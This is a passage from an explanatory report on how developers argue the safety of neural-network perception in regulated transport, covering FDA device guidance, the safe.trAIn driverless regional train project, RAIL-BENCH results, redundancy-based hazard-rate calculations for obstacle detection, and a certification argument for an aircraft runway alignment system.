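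The FDA has been slower to finish its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers them from design to monitoring in use. It published a 67-page draft in January 2025 that also deals with risks, data and the user interface, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, from the FDA's device centre, puts the final version on the "B-list" of documents that the agency publishes only if it has the resources.

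That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, apparently without a final version of the lifecycle guidance. Two days later, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Until the FDA completes the lifecycle guidance, manufacturers have final recommendations for planning changes but only draft recommendations for much of the related work.

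The FDA is also considering how much weight to give human supervision when assessing a device's risk. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the proposal rates risk by what the device does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The proposal treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. The mammography experiments suggest that the weight given to supervision should depend on how often the clinician notices the device's errors.

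## Rail: a safety argument for a driverless regional train

Signals keep trains apart, but on most railways only the driver watches for people and fallen trees on the track. The German research project safe.trAIn examined how developers could show that a system with neural networks does this job safely enough for a driverless regional train. Siemens led the publicly funded project from January 2022 to March 2025. Its 16 partners included AI companies, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV companies, which test and certify technical systems.

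Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, that the partners aimed to produce a prototype and a safety case concept, tested in simulation. They did not plan to prove safety completely or to put a train into service.

### Why metros could do without drivers first

Railway engineers divide automation into grades, abbreviated GoA. The table follows Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account by one of the project's research institutes.

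| Grade | Division of work |
|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver drives by sight, without automation |
| GoA 1 | The driver drives, and automation helps in some situations, such as braking |
| GoA 2 | The train runs automatically between stops, and the driver starts it and operates the doors |
| GoA 3 | There is no driver, but an attendant operates the doors and can take over |
| GoA 4 | There is no operating staff on board, but a control centre can intervene |

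Up to GoA 2, the driver looks out for obstacles. From GoA 3 onwards, the system has to do it.

Driverless trains have run since the 1970s, mainly on metros. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain that restricted access and platform doors let metro operators assume that the track is clear. A regional line has level crossings and open platforms, and trees or landslides can block it. A railway could hardly fence off and roof over its whole regional network, so a driverless regional train has to detect obstacles itself.

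The safe.trAIn partners chose two tasks for the system. It had to detect people on the track, to protect them, and large obstacles such as rocks, trees and cars, to protect the passengers. The design combined cameras, lidar and a map, and used detectors with and without AI. In the talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) gives the overall target as "as good as driver", which the partners translated into SIL 2 and a limit of about 1% on missed obstacles.

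### Learned models in the railway standards

The three European standards that matter most here are EN 50126, which describes how to manage reliability and safety over the life of a railway system, EN 50129, which sets out the safety case, and EN 50716, which covers software. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, point out that EN 50126 does not cover learned models and that EN 50716 describes the difficulties they pose only abstractly, in an annex.

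Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of TÜV Rheinland, quotes a table of software techniques from EN 50716 that marks AI and machine learning as "NR" (not recommended) at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The reason given in the annex is that engineers have no generally accepted and proven way to verify such software.

A company can depart from a "not recommended" rating in EN 50716 if it justifies this for its particular application. But it would also fall short of many of the standard's other requirements, such as those for development activities and documents. It would then have to show case by case that its own measures are as effective as the SIL demands. The partners looked for help in more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. For most of these documents, they found too little practical experience to say how a developer should apply them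 at a given SIL.

The rules for the train as a whole apply whether or not it contains a neural network, but evidence for the learned components is difficult to provide. Under EN 50129, developers should prevent systematic faults or find them by analysis, but they can find a network's errors only by testing. The partners therefore added a "Section 2½" to the standard's technical safety report. It covers dangerous errors that developers found in testing but could not remove, often because retraining might cause new ones.

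### Four steps from a concern to evidence

The partners organised their safety argument using a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. Developers start from a list of known weaknesses of AI and show that each is under control, whereas AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, follows the stages of development. The idea goes back to Willers and colleagues, who listed nine concerns about deep learning. Later researchers expanded that list, and the safe.trAIn version has 22 concerns.

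*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on the project's track detector, a network that labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. One example is the concern that the network lacks robustness, meaning that it performs poorly in difficult conditions.

First, a team of safety, AI and railway specialists selects the concerns that apply. If developers use no synthetic images, for example, the team can drop the concern about synthetic data. The team keeps robustness because a train's camera has to cope with dust and bad weather.

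**Step 2: tailor each concern to the use case.** "Robust" is too general to measure, and fog matters on a railway line but not inside a factory. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the concern into three goals:

- an argument that developers can leave deliberate attacks on the network out of consideration;
- sufficient robustness under the difficult conditions in the operational design domain (ODD);
- a search for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

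For the second goal, they list sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions of the image.

**Step 3: write verifiable requirements.** Each requirement must have a yes-or-no answer. For deliberate attacks, the team has to approve a written argument. The project's risk analysis had judged it very unlikely that anyone would craft images to deceive the train. For the difficult conditions, the requirement is:

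PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Here Dᵢ is a set of test images showing condition i, PI is the network's performance on them, and vᵢ is the lowest acceptable value. The network must pass under each condition separately. If every threshold were 0.8, a network that scored 0.95 with sensor noise and 0.70 in fog would fail, although its average is above 0.8. The search for unknown weaknesses produces its own test images, which have a separate threshold.

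**Step 4 is to assign measurements and remedies to phases of the life cycle.** Developers test robustness while they train and verify the network. They take real images, change the brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting, and measure the performance again. If the network misses a threshold, they correct the problem and repeat the test. They check for wrong labels when they prepare the data, but they can detect changes in the surroundings only once the train is running.

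The method makes it easy to see which concerns still lack evidence. It does not determine the thresholds, which Schnitzer and colleagues give only as symbols. They leave the values to the specialists, who should consider how likely and serious each condition is. SMIRK's developers had the same difficulty with their 7% limit on missed pedestrians.

For the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the overlap score that SMIRK's testers used for boxes, which is the shared area divided by the total area. This score can stay high even when the network misses distant track. If the track fills 100,000 pixels and its most distant stretch fills only 1,000, a network that misses that stretch but marks the rest perfectly scores 0.99. It would pass almost any threshold, even though the far end of the track may matter most because a train needs a long distance to stop.

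Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with every concern does not show how likely the system is to cause harm. The argument also depends on the list of concerns being complete, which nobody can guarantee.

### What the project could not demonstrate

Zeller and Schnitzer, who both work for Siemens, report the outcome for all 22 concerns.

| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Tests or data analysis can provide evidence | Overfitting and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness, biased data, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor division into training and test data |
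| Reviews, documents or established practice can provide evidence | ODD specification, performance requirements, development records, transparency to stakeholders, data sources, understanding of the data, model design, software integration |
| Tests on the target hardware or in the field can provide evidence | Hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| Not demonstrated | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
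| Considered irrelevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for the 17 concerns in the first three rows but publish no measured results. The table therefore shows only where they believe evidence can be obtained.

**Synthetic data.** Real images of accidents are scarce, so developers need synthetic ones. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking that the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic images, and that its internal activity is similar for both. The second check is useful because equal scores may depend on which images the testers happened to choose. The project could not show that the gap between real and synthetic images was small enough, and Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has done so.

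This result also weakens the argument about robustness. The robustness tests add artificial fog, glare and dirt to real images, so they are valid evidence only if these changes affect the network as real fog, glare and dirt do. Zeller and Schnitzer treat robustness as a concern that existing methods can settle, but the evidence for this use case depends on that condition, and they leave open whether it holds.

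**Corner cases.** Developers would need to identify and test the rare and difficult situations within the ODD. They would also need a monitor that reliably recognises out-of-distribution inputs during operation. Fraunhofer IKS developed a candidate, PROWL, which stores typical visual features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags anything that does not match. In Zeller's examples, it flags a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which belonged to the ODD in that test. These examples show that the method works in principle, but they do not give a detection rate.

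**Uncertainty.** A network's output can be uncertain because the image is poor, because the network has had too little relevant training, or because the situation lies outside its domain. Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address this concern, but Zeller's talk describes uncertainty handling as partially implemented in the prototype. The two accounts are compatible if the software calculated uncertainties but nobody tested whether they were right.

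**Data drift.** The train would need a monitor that detects in real time when its surroundings change or its performance falls. Methods for this exist, but the project did not apply them to the train.

All four concerns are largely about inputs that differ from the developers' data. Most of the concerns that Zeller and Schnitzer consider manageable involve things the developers can inspect before the train runs, such as labels, records and design decisions.

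### The assessor's verdict

TÜV Rheinland reviewed the example safety case at the end of the project, and Röhrig's report is more critical than the papers from Siemens. The first tests showed that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. The safety case was also unconvincing in many respects. Röhrig questions the choice of thresholds and whether the tests were numerous and representative enough. He also criticises the use of heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the network, because interpreting them is highly subjective.

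Röhrig and Zeller also differ on redundancy. Zeller presents it as one of five pillars of the safety case, because a second detector that works differently may find what the first one misses. Röhrig writes that the partners considered such independent paths but did not implement them concretely, and that it was unclear whether the combined system performed better than its parts. If no single detector is good enough, a high detection rate for the whole train could depend on redundancy.

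The partners also left out the qualification of software tools. A fault in training software can damage the neural network without anyone noticing, so railway engineers normally need evidence that such tools are trustworthy.

Some of these weaknesses may come from a lack of time and data. Test data arrived late, the partners extended the project by three months, and the final safety case was ready only near the end. Röhrig considers the general method promising if developers apply it more fully and precisely. TÜV Rheinland was a partner and led the work on requirements, so this assessment was not independent. But the criticism is more credible because a partner has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own project.

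The project produced two published specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 on describing an ODD for railways. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the partners in a related project, AutomatedTrain, presented it on 8 September 2026 with a Siemens Mireo train. Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility told Global Railway Review that the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* states a narrower goal of demonstrating driverless shunting and stabling trips, which move trains around yards and to their parking places. A successful demonstration is an engineering achievement, but it provides little evidence of how often the system would miss a person.

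### Why networks trained on roads struggle on rails

Researchers had no common test for railway perception until April 2026, when the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research first published RAIL-BENCH. Its five tasks are finding tracks, detecting objects, marking vegetation, following people through a video, and estimating the train's movement from its camera.

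The datasets are small compared with those for road driving. Bätz and colleagues provide 2,500 images for tracks and objects and 740 for vegetation. They chose the images by hand because successive images from a rural line are nearly identical, and they used images from different places for training and testing. The tracking task has only four video sequences, and the movement task covers less than 12 kilometres.

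The table shows how well one network, DINO-DETR, detected objects after training on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and then after additional training on railway images. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

| Object | General training only | With railway training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
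| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Catenary pole | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 21.2 |

The zeros occur because COCO has no category for either kind of pole. COCO contains many people, yet retraining still improved the score for them. Bätz and colleagues attribute this improvement to the different visual conditions on railways, where people on platforms, for example, often appear small and crowded together. On a stricter score averaged over all seven categories, the retrained network reached 39.6 for large, mostly visible objects but only 20.8 when the test included small and heavily hidden ones.

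Tracks also differ from road lanes because they branch at switches and some run almost horizontally across the image. One common measure for lane detection fails on horizontal lines and was designed for motorways with at most four lanes. Existing measures also allow a fixed error in pixels, which corresponds to a much larger real distance far from the camera than close to it. Bätz and colleagues therefore set the permitted error as a percentage of the track's width, which stays constant in reality. When they allowed an error of 10% of this width, about 16 centimetres, the best network scored 62.5 out of 100, and the best score fell to 51.9 when they allowed only 3%.

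These scores are not miss rates, so they are not directly comparable with safe.trAIn's 1% target. The networks are only starting points for other researchers. The object detector's additional training used just 1,500 railway images, and a real train would also use lidar and successive images. The benchmark's object categories also leave out rocks, landslides and fallen trees. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that developers can reuse a pedestrian detector from cars, along with its test results, and expect it to work equally well on a train.

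### The argument for ignoring concept drift

Data drift means that the distribution of images, P(x), changes because the camera records different scenes. Concept drift means that P(y | x) changes, where y is the correct answer for image x, so the same image now requires a different answer. Zeller and Schnitzer consider concept drift irrelevant because obstacles, such as humans, will not change significantly during the lifetime of a regional train.

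This is a good argument where the object is a person. Someone in a new style of clothing or on a new kind of scooter may confuse the network, but the correct label is still "person", so this is data drift. That makes protection against data drift more important, and the project did not demonstrate any.

The argument is weaker for large obstacles. The partners had to define "large", and the definition depends on what could injure the passengers. If an operator installed the same network in a lighter or faster train, a previously harmless branch might become dangerous even though it looked the same.

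The definition of a label can also vary. Schnitzer and colleagues note that one person might mark only the metal rails as track and another the whole structure. In RailSem19, an older set of railway images, plants growing on the track usually count as track, whereas in RAIL-BENCH, a newer set, they count as vegetation. Bätz and colleagues trained the same network, DeepLabV3+, on each set and tested it using RAIL-BENCH's definition. For low plants between the rails, the overlap between the predicted and correct areas was 0.1% after training on RailSem19 and 39.9% after training on RAIL-BENCH. The two sets differ in other ways, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

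Concept drift on a railway would therefore come more from new rules, vehicles or labels than from changes in the obstacles. The Landscape could cover it with a simple verifiable requirement that the specialists check whether the old labels are still correct whenever the train, its permitted speed or the definition of an obstacle changes.

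## Rail: calculating a failure rate for obstacle detection

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) try to calculate how often a train would miss an obstacle, which the safe.trAIn argument does not show. They assume an error rate for each detector and work out whether several detectors together can meet a tolerable hazard rate. Their example is a freight train with no staff on board, running at up to 120 km/h on an ordinary open line. They conclude that obstacle detection for such a train is already certifiable, even with cameras alone. They limited the speed because they knew of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

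### Where the target comes from

The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Gleirscher and colleagues accept this at most once in ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), which corresponds to SIL 3, the second strictest level. They take the rate from a 2018 analysis by Rangra and colleagues and justify it by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. A German project, ATO-RISK, also concluded that SIL 3 was the strictest level needed and described conditions under which a lower level might be enough. European railway standards set no official rate because they do not yet cover driverless trains.

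Other analyses give different results. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites one that assigns automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. It also cites safe.trAIn's limit of 1% on missed obstacles. Converting that limit to an hourly rate requires an estimate of how often obstacles appear. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a train meets an obstacle, or has unusable images, twice in 24 hours. On that assumption, the 1% limit equals about 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than 8,000 times the rate they accept. Their target allows one miss in roughly 830,000 encounters.

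A human driver is a natural benchmark. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, conclude from EU railway law that a detection system must be at least as safe as the driver it replaces. But nobody has a good failure rate for drivers. Thomas and Conrad mention a simplistic assumption of one error per 1,000 hours and a 2024 accident study, which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The 30% is not a detection rate, because often the train cannot stop in time even if the driver sees the obstacle. Still, both figures suggest that a system could match a human driver while falling far short of 10⁻⁷.

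### Six channels and four voters

Gleirscher and colleagues rely on redundancy, giving the same task to more than one component. A channel consists of a camera and software that analyses its images. Two channels form a module, in which one uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI. A voter, a simple program that compares the two outputs, reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one, and if they contradict each other for some time, it signals a fault.

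The complete system has three such modules and another voter, which brakes the train immediately unless all three modules agree. If the hardware and voters work correctly, the system misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

In a follow-up technical report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) confine the learned components to perception and leave braking decisions to conventional software that existing railway standards cover.

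The first of the calculation's five steps is to build a fault tree for one module. Its two main branches cover cases where the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, and cases where both channels fail together. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4 has removed all relevant mistakes from the hardware design and the conventional software, which leaves hardware faults and perception errors.

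### The coupon-collector test

The second step estimates how often each channel misses an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues propose sorting obstacle images into classes, then drawing images at random from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. They consider it impractical to estimate very small error probabilities by just showing the channel many obstacle images and counting the misses.

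The network's output determines the classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the output stays at "obstacle" throughout. They belong to different classes if every gradual change between them passes through images that the network classifies as clear track. For the conventional channel, images belong to the same class if they follow the same path through the program.

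Mathematicians know the question of how many draws this takes as the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a full set of coupons from packets. If pᵢ is the probability that a draw belongs to class i, the expected number of draws is:

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

For 100 equally likely classes, this simplifies to:

E(X) = 100 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

The first draw always produces a new class, but once 99 have appeared, the last one takes another 100 draws on average.

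A single rare class can greatly increase the number of draws needed. If people lying between the rails form a 101st class that makes up one in 10,000 obstacle images, the expected number of draws needed to see every class rises from 519 to about 10,000. For a 95% chance of seeing the rare class, testers need about 30,000 draws, by the rule of three.

The test is meant to find obstacle types that fit none of the known classes because the network does not recognise them. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a probability for such a type and keep drawing images until it would very likely have appeared. If it has not, they conclude that the known classes are complete. This takes as many images as counting misses directly, and a type rarer than they assumed could still be missing. The test's main advantage is that it also shows whether the images have covered all the classes the network has formed,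 which Peleska and colleagues consider essential for justifying the claim that the tests are comprehensive.

The sample size is manageable because, with redundancy, each channel can have a fairly high miss rate. Showing that a channel misses fewer than 4% of obstacles takes 75 independent images without a miss. Without redundancy, showing fewer than one miss in 830,000 encounters would take about 2.5 million images.

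The database is a bigger difficulty, because it has to contain obstacles in roughly the proportions in which trains meet them. Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers, who reported people, cars, large animals, branches, empty boxes and a snowman. If the database has no images of people lying on the track, testers cannot discover from it that the network misses them, however many images they draw.

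It is also unclear whether the classes are useful in practice. Gleirscher and colleagues cite recent mathematical methods for calculating them but do not report how many classes a real railway detector has. If gradual changes connected almost all obstacle images, there would be only one class, and a single image would cover it. The follow-up report develops the mathematics and adds an upper confidence limit for the error probability. Thomas and Conrad, writing later, still see no universally accepted way to measure how thoroughly tests cover the inside of a learned component.

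They favour dividing the operational design domain into many narrow sets of conditions, each with its own requirements and tests. One set might be a person on a level crossing in rain. This would not reveal unforeseen obstacles either, but engineers and assessors could at least check the list for gaps.

### Testing whether the channels fail independently

The calculation multiplies the channels' miss probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. The third step is supposed to justify that assumption. For every test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A χ² test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, then compares the two sets of pixels. If it finds a relationship, the developers must retrain the network or change its structure.

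Peleska and colleagues consider two channels independent if they produce their results for different reasons, even when the results are the same. For example, one channel might recognise a vehicle on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

This reasoning has a gap, because detectors that recognize a car by different features can still miss it for the same reason. Darkness, for example, can hide both the wheels and the grille. A χ² test that finds no relationship also does not prove independence, because the sample may be too small to reveal one. Two good detectors should both rely on pixels in the same part of the image when they detect the same obstacle, so some relationship is to be expected.

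Counting joint misses would be a more direct test. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the channels are independent, both should miss the obstacle in about 16 of 10,000 independent images. If testers count 100 joint misses, multiplying the two miss rates gives the wrong joint rate, regardless of any evidence from the pixels.

### From 4% to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

In the fourth step, Gleirscher and colleagues build a Markov model of one module, describing the module as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them. The model follows the data through sensing, perception, communication and voting, and is used to calculate the probability that the module reports no obstacle and raises no warning. They leave the channels' error rates as variables so that developers can insert measured values later.

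The researchers conclude from published results that both types of channel currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. Their worked example assumes that each type misses 4%, so the probability that a module misses an obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Faults in the sensors and the voter make almost no difference.

The fifth step combines three modules:

Hazard rate = (2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

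The result is almost 300 times better than the target. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller systems.

| System | Probability of missing an obstacle | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Two modules would narrowly fail to meet the target. Three would meet it even if each missed one obstacle in ten, with a failure rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Meeting the target therefore depends much more on the assumption that the modules fail independently than on the quality of the detectors.

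Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but their inputs produce 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. They also give a module's miss probability as 0.0016 to 0.005 when the channels' error rates are between 2% and 10%, but multiplying those rates gives 0.0004 to 0.01.

The first discrepancy matters because the fifth step uses a rule from EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases, that exempts designers from having to detect triple faults. Gleirscher and colleagues apply the rule because each module's failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The corrected rate is still just below this limit, but if each channel missed 5% of obstacles instead of 4%, the module's rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the exemption would no longer apply.

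### How common causes undo the gain

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several supposedly independent components. Suppose that a share β of a module's misses has a cause that affects all three modules, and that the rest are independent. The hazard rate is then approximately:

(2/24) · [β · 0.0016 + ((1 − β) · 0.0016)³]

| Share of misses with a common cause | Misses per hour | Compared with the target |
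|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 times higher |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

If only 1% of misses have a common cause, the hazard rate becomes almost 4,000 times higher. To meet the target, no more than about one miss in 1,300 may have a common cause. A fourth module would not help, because the same event would affect it too.

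Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect this, because dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, while snow and sand look like random noise. If either of a module's two channels raises the alarm, the train makes an emergency stop.

This may work well in dense fog, but thin fog or a low sun can leave the rails visible and still hide a person further ahead. Tesla's monitor had similar trouble with glare. Gaps in the training data are another possible common cause. All three networks may miss an object that was absent from their training data, and railway images are so scarce that separately trained networks could easily share many of them.

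Other sensors would reduce the dependence on visibility. Peleska and colleagues suggest pairing a camera with radar as one way to build a module. They also write that no available technology is precise and reliable enough to detect obstacles alone, so several must be combined. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, repeated in the same report, that cameras alone would be enough.

The calculation probably overstates the hazard rate because it assumes one event every 12 hours. The 68 drivers in the Serbian survey had worked for 21.7 years on average and reported 743 collisions and near misses in total, or about one per driver every two years. If a driver spends 1,500 hours a year at the controls, that is one event every 3,000 hours. At that frequency, all the rates in the table would fall by a factor of 250, and even a common-cause share of 10% would meet the target.

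The survey is not conclusive, because many of its numbers are drivers' estimates and it did not count hours with unusable images. But it shows how much the requirements depend on obstacle frequency, which nobody has measured well. Thomas and Conrad also expect that better data on obstacle frequency could substantially lower the requirements.

### The price in false stops

In this design, if one of the six channels wrongly reports an obstacle, its module does too, the three modules no longer agree, and the train brakes. The Markov model does not calculate how often this would happen, because it covers only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, not a clear track.

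Suppose that each channel examines ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image per million, a thousand times less often than SMIRK's developers allowed. If every false alarm triggers braking, the train stops without reason roughly once every five hours. Developers could require several consecutive detections before the train brakes, but this would use up stopping distance and could make the system miss a real obstacle that it detects only briefly.

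Rosić and colleagues warn against always assuming the worst. Emergency braking can derail a train, and most objects on or near the track are harmless. A driver who sees a track worker will usually just sound the horn, because the worker is trained to step aside, but may brake from far away for a small child. A train without staff also stays stopped for longer, because nobody is there to carry out the procedures required before it continues. Thomas and Conrad accordingly list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals.

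### Who could approve such a system

EN 50129 allows redundancy as a protection only against random hardware faults. A network's errors are systematic, so Gleirscher and colleagues accept that the railway standards alone cannot be the basis for certification. They also use UL 4600, which permits an argument about the remaining errors of a learned component. UL 4600 sets no maximum error rate, so an assessor would have to decide whether the evidence for independence is good enough. The calculation still uses the triple-fault rule from EN 50129, whose redundancy provisions do not cover a network's errors.

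Thomas and Conrad agree that most safety-critical uses need several different detectors, because a single learned component can reach only a low integrity level. They would add monitoring during operation and checks against maps and positioning data. There is little practical evidence that such combinations work on railways, and safe.trAIn did not provide any.

Rosić and colleagues propose using learned detectors widely on trains with an attendant before certifying them for trains without staff. This would provide real obstacle images and, if operators recorded every channel's output, a count of how often the channels missed the same obstacle. However, trains at that grade of automation already have no driver watching the track, so it would be safer to collect the data on trains that still have one.

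## Aviation: arguing that a runway vision system can be certified

The rail calculation depends on three camera modules failing independently. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft system that also has three cameras and three networks, but argues for its safety without calculating a failure rate. The researchers work for GE, which makes aircraft engines and avionics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, published their report in July 2026 with a notice that it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, so the FAA has not approved it. The only part that exists is a small network that other researchers had trained on images from a flight simulator.

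### Three cameras and a very small network

After touchdown, the system must keep the aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway until the aircraft stops. Paul and colleagues suggest it could be used when the pilots are incapacitated, as they were in the 2005 Helios Airways crash.

One camera sits at the nose and one on each wing. Each sends its images to a separate perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter is a runtime monitor that should block images unlike the training data. The network uses each image that passes to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. The flight management system, the computer that plans the aircraft's path, compares the results from the three units and sends a steering correction to the autopilot. The design has two versions, one with a human who can override the autopilot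 and one without.

The images come from a public Stanford University collection and show a simulated Cessna 208B moving along a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky. The researchers who trained the network kept it simple so that they could analyse it with a mathematical verification tool. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, removed the colour and reduced each picture to 8 by 16 pixels. If the first of the network's four layers just holds these 128 pixels, the network has about 2,300 adjustable values, compared with 7.5 million in SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

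They trained four networks, each on one lighting condition, and a fifth on all four conditions together, using 179,327 images. The table gives the mean squared error on test images, with the errors in distance and angle combined.

| Lighting in the test images | Network trained on that lighting only | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
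| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions for their safety argument. Its error at night is four to six times its error in the other conditions, a large difference, though they overstate it as "an order worse". The networks trained on only one daytime condition did far worse at night, with errors between 69 and 103.

These numbers are hard to interpret for an aircraft. If the error measure adds squared metres to squared degrees, as the definitions of the outputs suggest, the typical position error could be as much as four metres at night and just under two in daytime. Paul and colleagues set no maximum permitted error, so even the daytime results cannot count as a pass.

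The test images also show the same runway as the training images, so they provide no evidence about other runways. All of them come from a simulated camera on the right wing. The design needs two more cameras with different views, and there are no results for either.

### From a distorted image to a catastrophic failure

Aircraft engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they identify how each function could fail and what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board. The severity of the worst effect determines the development assurance level (DAL), aviation's version of an integrity level.

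| Severity | Effect | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, or the death or incapacitation of a pilot, normally with the loss of the aircraft | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, which the crew can handle | D |
| No safety effect | None | E |

The GE assessment traces one failure through three levels. At the aircraft level, the hazard is incorrect steering, which can make a safe landing impossible. Paul and colleagues rate this as catastrophic, so the function needs DAL A. One level down, misleading corrections from the perception units cause the flight management system to calculate the wrong path. At the lowest level, a network gives a wrong distance or angle because its image contains noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include.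 This error can contribute to the catastrophic outcome, so the network is also assigned DAL A.

The rating is partly an assumption. Paul and colleagues had already applied their method to a DAL D system, where a failure would have only minor effects, and wanted a harder case. They give the same rating whether or not a human can override the autopilot. This is cautious but reasonable, because a pilot may have very little time to react while the aircraft is still moving fast.

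The input filter can also contribute to a catastrophic failure. Eye-screening software can safely withhold a diagnosis, but an aircraft that has just landed still has to be steered. If a camera's calibration drifts, the filter may correctly block its images, leaving that unit with no output. If all three units stop producing output, the aircraft loses its steering guidance, which Paul and colleagues also rate as catastrophic.

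For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must also be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, developers would need three billion failure-free hours to show this by testing alone. Paul and colleagues do not attempt such a calculation, and they list how to quantify a network's failure probability as an open problem.

### Three properties instead of a list of activities

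DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets objectives for each stage of development, many of which assume that engineers can trace code back to requirements. The FAA began work on an alternative in 2016, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Under this approach, called the Overarching Properties, developers must show that the finished product has three properties:

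- Intent: the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what the users need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The white paper warns that these properties are too abstract to be a complete certification method and that developers must first refine them. Paul and colleagues attempt this for neural networks. For each property, they write an argument with a claim and the premises that would justify it. Developers must then provide evidence for every premise, but may choose how.

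The argument for intent covers the training data as well as the written requirements, because the data act as an implicit specification. The developers must show that the data fit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples, and that nobody will use the network outside its intended scope.

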